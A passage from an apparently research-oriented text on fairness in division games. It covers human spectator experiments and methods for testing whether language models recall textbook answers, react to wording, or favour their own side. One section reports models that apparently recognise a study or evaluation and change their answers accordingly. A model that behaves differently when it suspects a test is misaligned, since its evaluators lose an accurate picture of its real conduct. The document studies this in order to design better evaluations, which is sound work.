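In the remaining role, the chooser will be one of the parties but doesn't yet know which. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice behind such a "veil of ignorance", and the economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each person. Such choosers can't favour their own side, but they face a gamble. Suppose a point is worth $1 to A and $2 to B, there are no outside options or caps, and a coin toss will decide whether the chooser becomes A or B. A chooser who cares only about their own payoff picks the following split.

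| Chooser's attitude to risk | A / B in points | A / B in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 0 / 100 | 0 / 200 |
| Square-root utility | 33.3 / 66.7 | 33.3 / 133.3 |
| Logarithmic utility | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| Looks only at the worse outcome | 66.7 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 |

The third chooser chooses the Nash split and the fourth chooses equal money, though neither has a view about fairness. Rawls would not have let the choosers know even their own attitude to risk, but, as Konow objects, it is hard to imagine how anyone would reason without knowing that.

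Choosing behind the veil also hides the differences that many of these games are meant to test. If a point is worth the same to both parties, every efficient split gives the chooser 50 points on average, and a risk-averse chooser prefers 50/50 whether A produced 80 of the points or 20. Asking the parties for a fair split before a draw assigns their roles is a remedy for self-serving judgements. It therefore works best if their answers don't determine their payoffs, because otherwise the answers partly reflect how much risk they are willing to take.

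### How a stake changes the division

Most spectators in Konow's experiment with letters and envelopes ignored arbitrary differences in the credit per letter. Croson and Konow (2009), in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, measured how having a stake changes people's choices. They use the term "moral bias" for the difference between a stakeholder's choice and a spectator's. People who can divide money between themselves and a stranger give away about 30% on average. If a spectator would give the stranger 50%, the moral bias is 20 percentage points.

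In the first stage of their experiment, either a participant called X or a random draw divided $10 between X and Y. In a second stage, which nobody had been told about, either Y or an outsider, Z, divided another $20 between X and Y, choosing a division for every possible result of the first stage. Z received a separate fee of $20. Thirty pairs or trios took part in each of the four versions.

Suppose the random draw gave X $8 and Y $2. A spectator who wants both to end up with $15 gives X $7 and Y $13. If X, rather than the random draw, had chosen the first division and the spectator gives X less than $7, the difference is a punishment. Croson and Konow found that people with a stake punished more and rewarded less than spectators did. The spectators were also more willing to punish than to reward, so self-interest explains only part of the imbalance between punishment and reward.

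In this experiment, the spectators' choices had less unexplained variation than the stakeholders', which eases the worry that people with nothing at stake will answer carelessly.

### Spectators in two countries and a business school

Almås and colleagues recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, in samples that largely matched the two populations. Each spectator decided the pay of two real workers who had done the same online task. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing, and the spectator could move any whole number of dollars between them. For some spectators, a lottery had decided who got the $6. For others, the money had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had decided, and each dollar taken from the winner gave the other worker only 50 cents.

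When a lottery had decided which worker got the $6, 53.5% of Americans and 78.4% of Norwegians split the money equally. When the $6 had gone to the more productive worker, the figures fell to 15.3% and 35.6%. The loss of money in the third version had little effect in either country. Across all versions, Americans gave 29.2% of the money to the worker who started with nothing, and Norwegians gave 38.9%.

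Workers' expectations can't easily explain these choices. The workers didn't know the pay for the task in advance and never learned who had started with the $6. In a follow-up with 1,340 spectators, the choices were almost the same when the workers did know.

Preuss and colleagues ran much the same experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who each made all three kinds of decision. The students left more inequality in place than other Americans did. In their first decisions, they let the winner of a coin toss keep about 71% of the money on average and the better performer about 80%, compared with about 65% and 79% in four representative American samples. The students also reacted strongly when redistribution wasted money, unlike the general public in the 2020 experiment.

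Both studies estimated how many spectators held each of three views, similar to those in the Norwegian investment game. Here, egalitarians always split the money equally, meritocrats reward better performance but not luck, and libertarians leave the money where it is, even when a lottery decided who got it.

| Spectators | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
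| Americans | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Norwegians | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| MBA students | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

The large share of MBA students who fit none of the three views doesn't seem to be due to carelessness. These students took as long to decide as the others and passed an attention check equally often. Many of them chose coherently, for example giving the winner $4 of the $6 after a coin toss and $5 after a difference in performance, so they rewarded luck, but less than performance. A designer who offers spectators only the splits that familiar rules prescribe would miss this pattern.

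These experiments reveal less about the proportional split than the label "meritocratic" suggests. Spectators knew who had done better but not by how much, so they could not have divided the money in proportion to output. The "libertarian" choices are also hard to interpret. One worker already had the money, and spectators who left it there may have respected existing holdings or just been reluctant to interfere. Almås and colleagues accept that their definition of a libertarian amounts to someone who finds the status quo fair. Both problems disappear if the spectator sees exact contributions and divides 100 points from a joint account that belongs to neither party yet.

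### Do informed spectators agree?

Konow thinks that impartial people share values and disagree mainly because they lack information. If so, their judgements should move closer together as they learn more. He tested this with eight written scenarios, including one about how far a pulp mill should reduce its pollution when doing so would eliminate jobs. Some respondents read only the basic facts, and others also read a passage about the consequences. The extra information shifted people's answers, reduced the spread of those answers and affected them more than personal characteristics did.

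In *The Moral High Ground* (Konow 2008), relevant information even reduced the bias of people with a stake until it was no longer statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the accident case, where students who knew their roles while reading the evidence became more biased. But Konow's respondents were judging policy scenarios, whereas the students were about to bargain over money. The evidence also gave the students plenty of material for arguing their own side.

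The results from the United States and Norway suggest that impartial spectators won't fully agree. The spectators had identical information and no stake, yet the share who were egalitarian was more than twice as large in Norway as in the United States. Konow could reply that they didn't know how much more productive the better worker was. Knowing this might bring meritocrats closer to each other, but it wouldn't reconcile them with someone who would split the money equally whatever the workers had done. It therefore seems wrong to treat the average spectator's award as the fair split. A designer should report how many spectators chose each split and who the spectators were.

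Konow points out that people without a material stake can still identify with one of the parties. For example, a spectator who runs a small workshop may sympathise with B. Swapping the names and occupations of A and B for some spectators helps to detect this.

### Language models as spectators

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 to divide objects, and sometimes money, among people who valued the objects differently. The cases came from a 2007 questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's. In one case, three people share three objects and 5 units of money.

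| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's value | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person's value | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person's value | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets object 1, the second gets object 2 and the third gets object 3, their bundles are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Of the human respondents, 55.1% proposed this division. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 never did.

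Under the equal outcome, only the third person is envious, because they would rather have object 1. Giving them the 5 units removes that envy but makes the values 45, 40 and 50. Few people and hardly any models chose this outcome. Across the cases without money, though, the models proposed envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones.

Some of the models usually chose the equal division when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a menu of four or five divisions and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o did so more than 60% of the time in each of five cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never chose it.

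The models' explanations suggest why the first two performed so differently on the two tasks. They often handed out objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality. Their proposals may therefore have reflected how they searched for an answer more than what they considered fair. A menu removes the need to search, but it can draw attention to an option the model would not have considered.

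Dividing 100 points between two parties is much easier, and newer models calculate better, but finding the Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) split still takes some calculation. A designer can ask for a split in an open question and then, in a new conversation, offer a menu that shows what each party would get from each option. If the model proposes 50/50 but chooses the KS split from the menu, its first answer was weak evidence for the equal split.

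In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models judged how one player had divided $30 with another. They could accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of that sum to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models punished often. The experiment doesn't cleanly test impartial spectators, because punishing costs the judge money. Croson and Konow make the same objection to similar experiments on people, and count such judges as stakeholders. Punishing a $25/$5 division also doesn't show which division the judge would have preferred.

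### Language models as arbitrators and mediators

Most recent work on models that settle disputes doesn't ask them to divide anything. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), five models with web search ruled on 259 disputed bets from Polymarket, a prediction market. The three best models matched the final rulings 88–90% of the time. These disputes concern whether an event met the terms of a bet, so the result shows that models can apply written terms to facts, but it doesn't show how they would divide a surplus when both parties accept the facts.

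*Silent Arbitration* (2026) is more relevant to splitting the difference, although it tests conflicts between two instructions with equal authority over the model. In one of its scorings, models sided with one instruction in 47% of cases and compromised in 29%. Of the compromises, 54% were away from the midpoint, so about one answer in eight was in the middle. Models don't seem to split every difference automatically. But instructions are not claims to a share, and the midpoint between two instructions is harder to find than the midpoint between two numerical demands.

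Mediators help parties reach an agreement but can't impose one, so researchers usually judge them by what happens to the dispute. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test based on 972 Chinese legal cases, scores mediators by how the parties' states change during the conversation, and finds persistent weaknesses in current models. Such a score is useful for comparing mediators but not for identifying a fairness rule, because a mediator could calm both parties and persuade B to accept ten points when no impartial judge would consider that enough.

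A mediation experiment can also show whether the parties know what they want. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares models with novice human mediators in a buyer-seller dispute. Participants divided 100 points among the issues to show their priorities before the dispute, and restated them afterwards. The two sets of priorities had a correlation of only 0.58, so a Nash or KS agreement calculated from the first set might no longer have been the right one at the end.

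### Language models judging their own share

Han and colleagues put seven models in the position of a party, using questions that 150 people had already answered. Each person had judged ten divisions of ten objects among four people, always from the point of view of one recipient. The models found fewer divisions acceptable than people did. When only the recipient's own objects were visible, people found 80% of the divisions that gave the recipient about a fair share by common standards acceptable, compared with 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. When everyone's objects were visible, people found 86% of such divisions acceptable and Terra 19%.

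One of those standards, "proportionality", means that each person gets at least an equal share, here a quarter of the total. The study therefore doesn't show that models favour paying people by contribution.

Some questions offered the recipient a swap with someone else. When a swap would have benefited both, people made it less than half the time and every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped the other person but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Some of these swaps may have been mistakes, since participants had many numbers to compare. Three of the models were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

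Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three models that could see everyone's objects, and found that it changed with the question. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models often compared it with a quarter of the total or with what others had. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. "Is 60 points acceptable to you?" and "Would you rather have 60 or 70?" may therefore produce answers based on different standards, even though A's situation is the same.

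These results do not show how much the models' answers depend on having a stake, because Han and colleagues left testing impartial judges for future work. Hosseini and Khanna tested impartial judges, but with different models and cases. A direct comparison would need to test the same model on the same game, both as a player with a stake and as an impartial judge.

### The same game in three roles

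A designer can present the same game to a model in separate conversations, assigning it the role of A, B or a spectator. The facts, numbers and answer format stay the same, and only the sentence that assigns the role changes. As A or B, the model states how many points it demands. As a spectator, it divides the points between A and B.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and either party can use all of them. A model demands 70 points as A and 55 as B, the same as the agent in the earlier role swap. As a spectator, it awards 60 to A and 40 to B.

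| Role | Demand for itself | Spectator's award to that party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 15 |

The differences measure how far the model favours its own side in each role. The role swap alone gives only their total, 25 points, and the spectator's award is needed to divide that total between the roles. If the model had awarded 50/50 as a spectator, the same demands would have given differences of 20 and 5.

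Each role needs repeated conversations, because a model may answer differently each time. If its answers in each role have a standard deviation of ten points, 50 conversations per role give the difference between two roles' mean answers a standard error of two points, which is enough to detect a difference of ten points but not one of two. The numbers must also leave room for a selfish answer. If B's cap is 50 and the spectator already gives B 50, the model can't favour itself as B without wasting points.

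The differences can also reflect strategy, because a demand of 70 may leave room for concessions or come from a fear that B will refuse. To measure this, the designer can add a version in which A divides the points and B must accept. If the spectator gives A 60 points, A takes 75 when B can't refuse, and A demands 70 when B can, then self-interest adds 15 points and the fear of refusal subtracts 5.

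Konow had some participants divide money between themselves and a partner, others divide it between two strangers, and a third group do both. People who have persuaded themselves that they deserve more should apply the same standard when they divide for strangers, but people who knowingly took too much may not. A designer can have the model play A and then, in the same conversation, judge an identical case between two other parties. If it awards the party in A's position 66, instead of the 60 it awards when it hasn't played A, playing A has shifted its stated standard by six points. The shift doesn't prove that the model deceived itself, because it might only be staying consistent with what it has already written.

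The same model can also act as an arbitrator who sees both demands. If A demands 70 and B demands 55, the midpoint gives A 57.5. If A's demand rises to 90, the midpoint rises to 67.5. If the model's award to A also rises by ten points, that would show the model is splitting the difference, regardless of what it chose as a spectator.

The subtraction can't correct the spectator's award itself. If the model recognises a textbook game, it may repeat the textbook answer in every role. The differences between roles would then be close to zero, and the model would look impartial without having worked out a division for this case.

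The designer also can't predict a negotiation from the award alone. Two models might both give A 60 as spectators, while one demands 62 for itself and the other demands 85. The spectator's award is better evidence of which split a model considers fair. The demands matter more if the model is about to negotiate, and the designer has to collect them in the role the model will have.

A language model told that it is party A may also make a high demand for reasons other than self-interest, since it is playing a role and can't spend the points. The demand may reflect a prediction of how a person in A's place would behave, or a standard for how a loyal representative should act. The disputants in *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of mediators, are likewise models playing people in conflict. Even people can respond weakly to a role on paper. Hosseini and Khanna report that respondents to the 2007 questionnaire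 did not answer significantly differently when they were one of the recipients, whereas all four models did.

A designer can test how much the role description matters by telling the model that it is A, that it represents A, or that it represents A and should get as many points as possible. If the model demands 62, 70 and 90 respectively, and the spectator's award is 60, the model has no single level of self-interest. The designer could also make the points useful, for example by letting the model spend them on hints for a later task that it must complete. The model would then have a reason to demand more, although that reason would still come from a task the designer assigned.

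## When a language model recognises the game or reacts to its wording

A model can look impartial in every role just by repeating a textbook answer. Language models learn from much of what economists have written about division games over the decades, including the rules, the results and the answers recommended in textbooks. An answer is contaminated if it comes from that writing rather than from the facts of the case.

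Two especially familiar games are the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept, and the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Textbooks usually describe an equal offer as fair, and accepting any positive amount as rational for a selfish responder. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o chose $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator games and, as a responder, was always willing to accept $1. GPT-4o could have picked up both answers from textbooks, but a generous person would also share equally as the dictator, and accept $1 as the responder so that the other player could keep $99.

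Newer models recognise such games easily. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, by showing them the instructions from 576 published simulations and asking what each simulation was meant to study. The models were right in 65% of cases overall. They were right about 95% of the time for ultimatum games, dictator games and similar bargaining over a division, and about 54% of the time for studies of negotiation. In an earlier pilot with older models such as GPT-4o, the overall figure was 51%, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

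### The dispute over data leakage

It is less clear how much recognising a game affects what a model does. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised an experiment in which groups of models seemed to develop shared conventions. The models met in random pairs, and each picked a name from a list. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. After many rounds, the whole group usually settled on one name. Barrie and Törnberg objected that models familiar with research on coordination games could produce the same outcome by imitating what they had read.

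Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models knew the game by showing each one the instructions ten times and asking whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the choice that had matched. They did less well at predicting that the whole group would settle on one name, though many predicted this too. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual symbols would disguise the game, because its structure would still be recognisable. A completely new game might work, but researchers would also have to be able to learn something about human behaviour from it.

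In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), point out that no name in their game is better than any other, so a model can't learn from the literature which one to pick. When they asked models about the setup, every model assumed it had a single opponent, whereas most published experiments of this kind involve large groups. Models that stuck to the first name that matched would have kept the group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different names. A small minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the models were reproducing a known outcome.

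This is a good defence of a game with no known answer, but division games have one. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede in a footnote that leakage may make it impossible to test models on the ultimatum game. In their informal experiments in early 2024, most models gave the literature as the basis for their choices. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence, so a better test would be to change the game until the memorised answer no longer fits.

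### Four versions of the same game

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this in August 2026 with twelve open-weight models and five kinds of experiment. Each came in four versions:

- the standard game
- a new cover story and new labels with the same payoffs
- new wording and somewhat different numbers
- payoffs that make the familiar behaviour unprofitable.

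In the standard ultimatum game over 100 points, accepting any offer above zero gives the responder more points than rejecting it, but people often reject offers below about a third. In the version with altered payoffs, a responder who rejects gets 40 points. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now reject 37 and accept 45, while one who repeats the human pattern would still accept 37.

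Bin Tareaf's rule classifies models by the share of their decisions that fit the altered payoffs. A model counts as following the payoffs if that share is at least 70%, as following the script if it is at most 30%, and as mixed otherwise. Whether a decision fits depends on the offer, because rejecting earns more than accepting only if the offer is below 40.

At first the models made the offers to each other. A model answering from memory would respond differently from one answering based on the payoffs only if the offer was between 30 and 40 points, and seven of the nine models never received such an offer. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games for each offer.

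The cut-offs of 70% and 30% would work badly on this schedule. A responder who rejected every offer up to 30 and accepted the rest would choose profitably at seven of the nine offers, or 78%, and count as following the payoffs despite using the human threshold. One who accepted everything would choose profitably at three offers, or 33%, and count as mixed. Bin Tareaf sensibly bases the conclusions on each model's threshold, the point where it switches from rejecting offers to accepting them.

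| What happened to the threshold when rejecting paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It appeared only now, at 30 | 1 |
| The model had no threshold | 3 |

R1-Distill, the only model in the group trained specifically to reason, was also the only one to succeed. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. This looks more like a failure to respond to the payoffs than like recall.

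Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold. With the altered payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. However, the model had no threshold in the standard game, where a remembered human threshold should have appeared, and this weakens the evidence for recall. Generosity might also explain the result. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a mildly generous responder might accept 33, giving up 7 points so that the proposer can keep 67, and still reject 30. A designer could rule out generosity by letting the proposer keep the same amount whether the responder accepts or rejects.

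Another game provides better evidence of recall in Qwen3-32B. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, people often stop cooperating in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating gave the higher payoff in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

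Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised the experiment, and their answers did not predict how they behaved. A model can therefore name a game without copying its results, as Flint Ashery and colleagues argued. It may also copy the results of a game it cannot name.

Behaviour that looks like recall can have other causes, such as the order in which options are listed. In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, six models agreed on a name almost at once when all the agents saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw them in its own random order, most models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long.

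The models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the one reasoning model completed only part of the tests. Much stronger models now exist and may follow altered payoffs more reliably, so the study's design is more useful than the proportions in the table.

### When only the words change

A language model that recalls a game can give the same answer even when the payoffs change, and it can also change its answer when only the wording changes.

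In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game with different amounts, units and system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and repeated each ten times. Most models' splits centred on 50/50, whereas people usually give away much less than half. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 hardly moved from an equal split in any setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more, and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. The longer system prompt from DeepSeek's product made four of the models more generous.

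Claude 3 Haiku's choice of 50/50 was stable across wordings but Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices were not, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of how much wording matters to language models. Claude's stability also doesn't show that it had a reason for choosing 50/50, because a memorised answer would be stable too.

The cover story can matter even more. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A model wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic, relationship between the players, and real or imaginary setting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 chose what to do in each story. When the players were allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of the stories set in the real world and 37% of those set in an imaginary one.

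That is an extreme case. Across all topics, GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of stories in both settings, because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Swapping the labels A and B on the two choices, which shouldn't matter, changed 15% of the answers from Claude and Llama and 21% of those from GPT-4o.

Some of the variation may come from the payoffs, because the stories describe outcomes in words and don't always preserve the original game. In one published example, two fifth-century empires can each build up their armies or invest in their economies. They can expect "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest, so mutual cooperation has no clear advantage. A designer who uses a model to write stories about a division should therefore supply the numbers and check that each appears in the finished text.

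These models mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma in 16.5% to 70.5% of their explanations, depending on the model. Even when they named the game, their choices varied just as much with the framing story.

Division games seem especially sensitive to wording. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games without changing the payoffs. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts choices from payoffs using some of the descriptions, then compared its predictions for a new description with those of a formula fitted directly to that description. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1, the average distance was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator game. These averages cover GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The distance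 doesn't measure how far the predicted split moved, because a small but consistent shift can produce a large value.

Asking these models to reason step by step helped in games with an explicit payoff table but hurt in the ultimatum game, where the average distance rose from about 0.44 to 0.53. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to follow the story's account of what is fair more closely. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and found it among the more stable ones, but not on the dictator or ultimatum game.

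More recent models react less to wording when one choice clearly pays more. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports tests of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Once the payoffs favoured one action, models that reasoned before answering played differently across twelve wordings in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Division games may not show the same stability, because a fair division has no single most profitable answer and so the story can influence the choice more.

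The format of an answer matters too. Wang and colleagues compared open questions with lists of 21 options for four models in five roles, and choices differed significantly between the formats in 55% of cases. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Changes like this, which gave the models the same information, had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, such as moral language or a selfish persona. A model can reasonably react to some changes of content, just as people reasonably divide fruit differently when a story says that someone needs the fruit rather than likes its taste.

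### A test set from the running example

A designer can turn the running example into a small set of tests. The textbook version calls A and B "players" and uses terms such as "disagreement payoff". In a new version, two printing firms have repaired an old press that can run for 100 hours a month. Firm A's repairs account for 80 of those hours and firm B's for 20. If the firms can't agree, A can rent 20 hours on another press and B has no alternative. B has work for only 50 hours, and an hour is worth the same to both.

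The table shows what each rule prescribes, with A's share first. Deal-me-out matches the equal split in every row.

| Version | Equal split | Equal gains and Nash | KS | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | 50/50 | 60/40 | 69.2/30.8 | 80/20 |
| New story, same numbers | 50/50 | 60/40 | 69.2/30.8 | 80/20 |
| New numbers: pie 240, A's outside option 60, B's cap 120, contributions 204 and 36 | 120/120 | 150/90 | 168/72 | 204/36 |
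| Names swapped: B now has A's contribution and outside option, and A has the cap | 50/50 | 40/60 | 30.8/69.2 | 20/80 |
| Familiar answer wrong: B's cap is 30 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 78.2/21.8 | 80/20 |

In the last row, a 50/50 split gives B 20 points that A could use but B can't. Neither an equal split nor equal gains is possible without wasting points, so the table gives the closest efficient split, 70/30. This row is a clearer test than giving A a high outside option, because hardly anyone would defend wasting 20 points.

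The order of the parties needs a separate test, because a model may favour whichever party comes first. Suppose the model gives the party that contributed 80 points 64 points when that party comes first and 56 when it comes second. The average, 60, is the award without the order effect, so coming first adds four points.

In a separate conversation, the designer asks the model whether the case resembles a known experiment and, if so, what people usually do in it. Asking this before the division could prompt the recall that the designer wants to detect. The designer should also check that the model has read the facts correctly, for example by asking how many of 50 points B could use if the cap were 30. Otherwise the designer might mistake a misreading for recall.

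*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) also proposes searching public training data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, to check that a new game's payoffs and names don't already appear there. This can catch a published case, but it can't show that a model was never trained on a similar division described in other words. Newly generated numbers and stories help because a model can't have memorised the answer to a case that didn't exist when it was trained.

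### Recall, framing or a stable rule

If a model answers 50/50 in every version, it is probably recalling the answer, especially if it wastes 20 points when B's cap is 30 and passes the comprehension question. A model that prefers equality would also answer 50/50 in most versions, but it would switch to 70/30 when B can't use more. Only the last row distinguishes the two, so without it researchers would mistake recall for a preference for equality.

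If a model instead gives 60/40 in the textbook version, 72/28 in the story about the press and 50/50 in a third story with the same numbers, it is reacting to framing. The designer needs several new stories to establish this, because a difference between the textbook version and one story could come from either framing or recognition of the game. If a model answers 50/50 in the textbook version but 60/40 in each of ten new stories, the familiar wording probably triggers a remembered answer, and the stories are a better guide to how the model usually divides a surplus.

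A model can also apply a method it has learned. The phrase "disagreement payoff" may lead it to treat the case as an exercise and calculate the Nash solution. It would then answer 60/40 and, with the new numbers, 150/90, just like a model that considers equal gains fair. If it makes the same calculation when two firms ask it for a fair schedule, it doesn't use the method only in response to textbook vocabulary.

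The best evidence that a model follows a stable rule is that its answer changes when the rule's prescribed split changes and otherwise stays the same. A model that follows equal gains should answer 60/40 in every story, 150/90 with the new numbers, 40/60 with the names swapped and 70/30 with the lower cap. Nash prescribes the same splits in all of these versions, so distinguishing it from equal gains still requires one of the earlier games with unequal values per point.

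### Is a learned norm still the model's own?

One objection is that people also learn norms from others, yet nobody calls their sense of fairness contaminated. Research findings can also change people's behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage.

The objection is right about where norms come from, but the important question is whether a model can apply what it learned to cases it hasn't seen. If a model has read about equal gains and applies the idea sensibly to a printing press, it has a norm that predicts what it will do in the next case. A model has only a remembered answer if it gives B 20 useless points because it has read that people split things equally.

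The text in a model's training data doesn't seem to determine by itself which norms the model adopts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers in 38 well-known games. The models were presumably trained on much of the same literature, but their willingness to cooperate differs across developers and generations. The paper attributes these "strategic personalities" to how the models were trained.

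Deciding what counts as a norm is harder when a model's answers depend on the story in a regular way. Robinson and Burden could predict 70–74% of each model's choices from the topic, the relationship between the players, the type of world and the order of the options. A norm could include cooperating more with allies than with enemies, as many people would, but not cooperating more because that option comes first. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which details of a story may legitimately change the division.

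### When a model suspects a test

A model may also change its answer because it treats the game as an evaluation, even if it doesn't recall the experiment. *Machine Spirits* (2026) searched for signs of recall in models' explanations of their price forecasts in a simulated asset market. OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations, mainly while working out how to maximise its earnings. It therefore seems to have treated the market as an experiment without necessarily recalling any results.

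*The PIMMUR Principles* describes agents that behaved differently when the purpose of a study was less obvious. The agents chose their friends and enemies, and the instructions listed everyone's current relationships. About 61% of the groups formed one of the patterns predicted by a well-known theory of social balance, and agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34%. Awareness of the theory may explain much of the drop, but the agents also had less information.

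To test for this in a division game, a designer can add a sentence that describes the case as an experiment on fairness. If a model gives 60/40 without the sentence and 50/50 with it, the model is adjusting its answer to what an experimenter would be expected to want. If the answer stays the same, recognising a test may have no effect, or the model may have already recognised the case as a test without the sentence.

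For a more informative comparison, the designer could put the division inside an ordinary work task. The model could be asked to draft next month's schedule from the two printing firms' repair records, B's order book and the price list of the other press. The request would not mention fairness or bargaining, and the model would have to find the contributions, the cap and the outside option itself. If it allocates 60 hours to A in the schedule but answers 50/50 in the textbook version, the schedule is a better guide to what it would do for real clients. The designer should first check that the model found all the relevant numbers, because it might split the hours equally only because it overlooked A's 20 hours on the other press.

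## From observed splits to a verdict on the rule

Suppose each of a hundred agents divides the 100 points of the running example. The equal split gives A 50 points, Nash and equal gains give A 60, and KS gives A 69.2. If half of the agents split equally and half follow KS, they award A 59.6 points on average, which is almost exactly the Nash split even though none of them chose it. Swapping the names of A and B doesn't reveal that the average is misleading, because A's average then falls to 40.4 and A's Nash share to 40.

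The average offer hid a similar divide in the Norwegian investment experiment. Cappelen and colleagues report that students offered their partners an average of 27.1% of the joint income, but 31% of offers were zero and 27% were exactly half.

Plotting all the answers shows the mixture if agents follow their rules exactly, but not always if their answers scatter. Two equally large groups form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 and 69.2 are slightly too close, so the plot shows a single peak at 59.6. The designer therefore needs several answers from each agent. An agent's answers will centre on 50 or 69.2 if it belongs to one of the two groups, and on 60 if it follows Nash.

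### A model of noisy answers

A simple model treats an answer as the rule's prescription plus an error. The agent usually aims for the prescribed share r and misses by a random amount with standard deviation σ. With probability h it just halves the points, and with probability u it names any whole number from 0 to 100. The probability that it awards A x points is then

P(x | r) = (1 − h − u) × N(x; r, σ) + u/101, plus h if x = 50,

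where N is the normal curve centred on r. Multiplying these probabilities over an agent's independent answers gives the likelihood of the rule, and the rule with the highest likelihood fits best.

Halving should have its own term because language models often do it without following a fairness rule. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, negotiating models requested equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, another allocation would have been better for the two models together. The paper treats equal requests as a shortcut that lets the models avoid finding out what each of them needs.

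The table compares Nash with KS for single answers, with σ at 10. The last column sets h at 10% and u at 5%.

| Award to A | Normal errors only | With halving and random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 381 times likelier under Nash | Equally likely |
| 50 | 3.8 times likelier under Nash | 1.1 times likelier under Nash |
| 60 | 1.5 times likelier under Nash | 1.5 times likelier under Nash |
| 70 | 1.6 times likelier under KS | 1.6 times likelier under KS |

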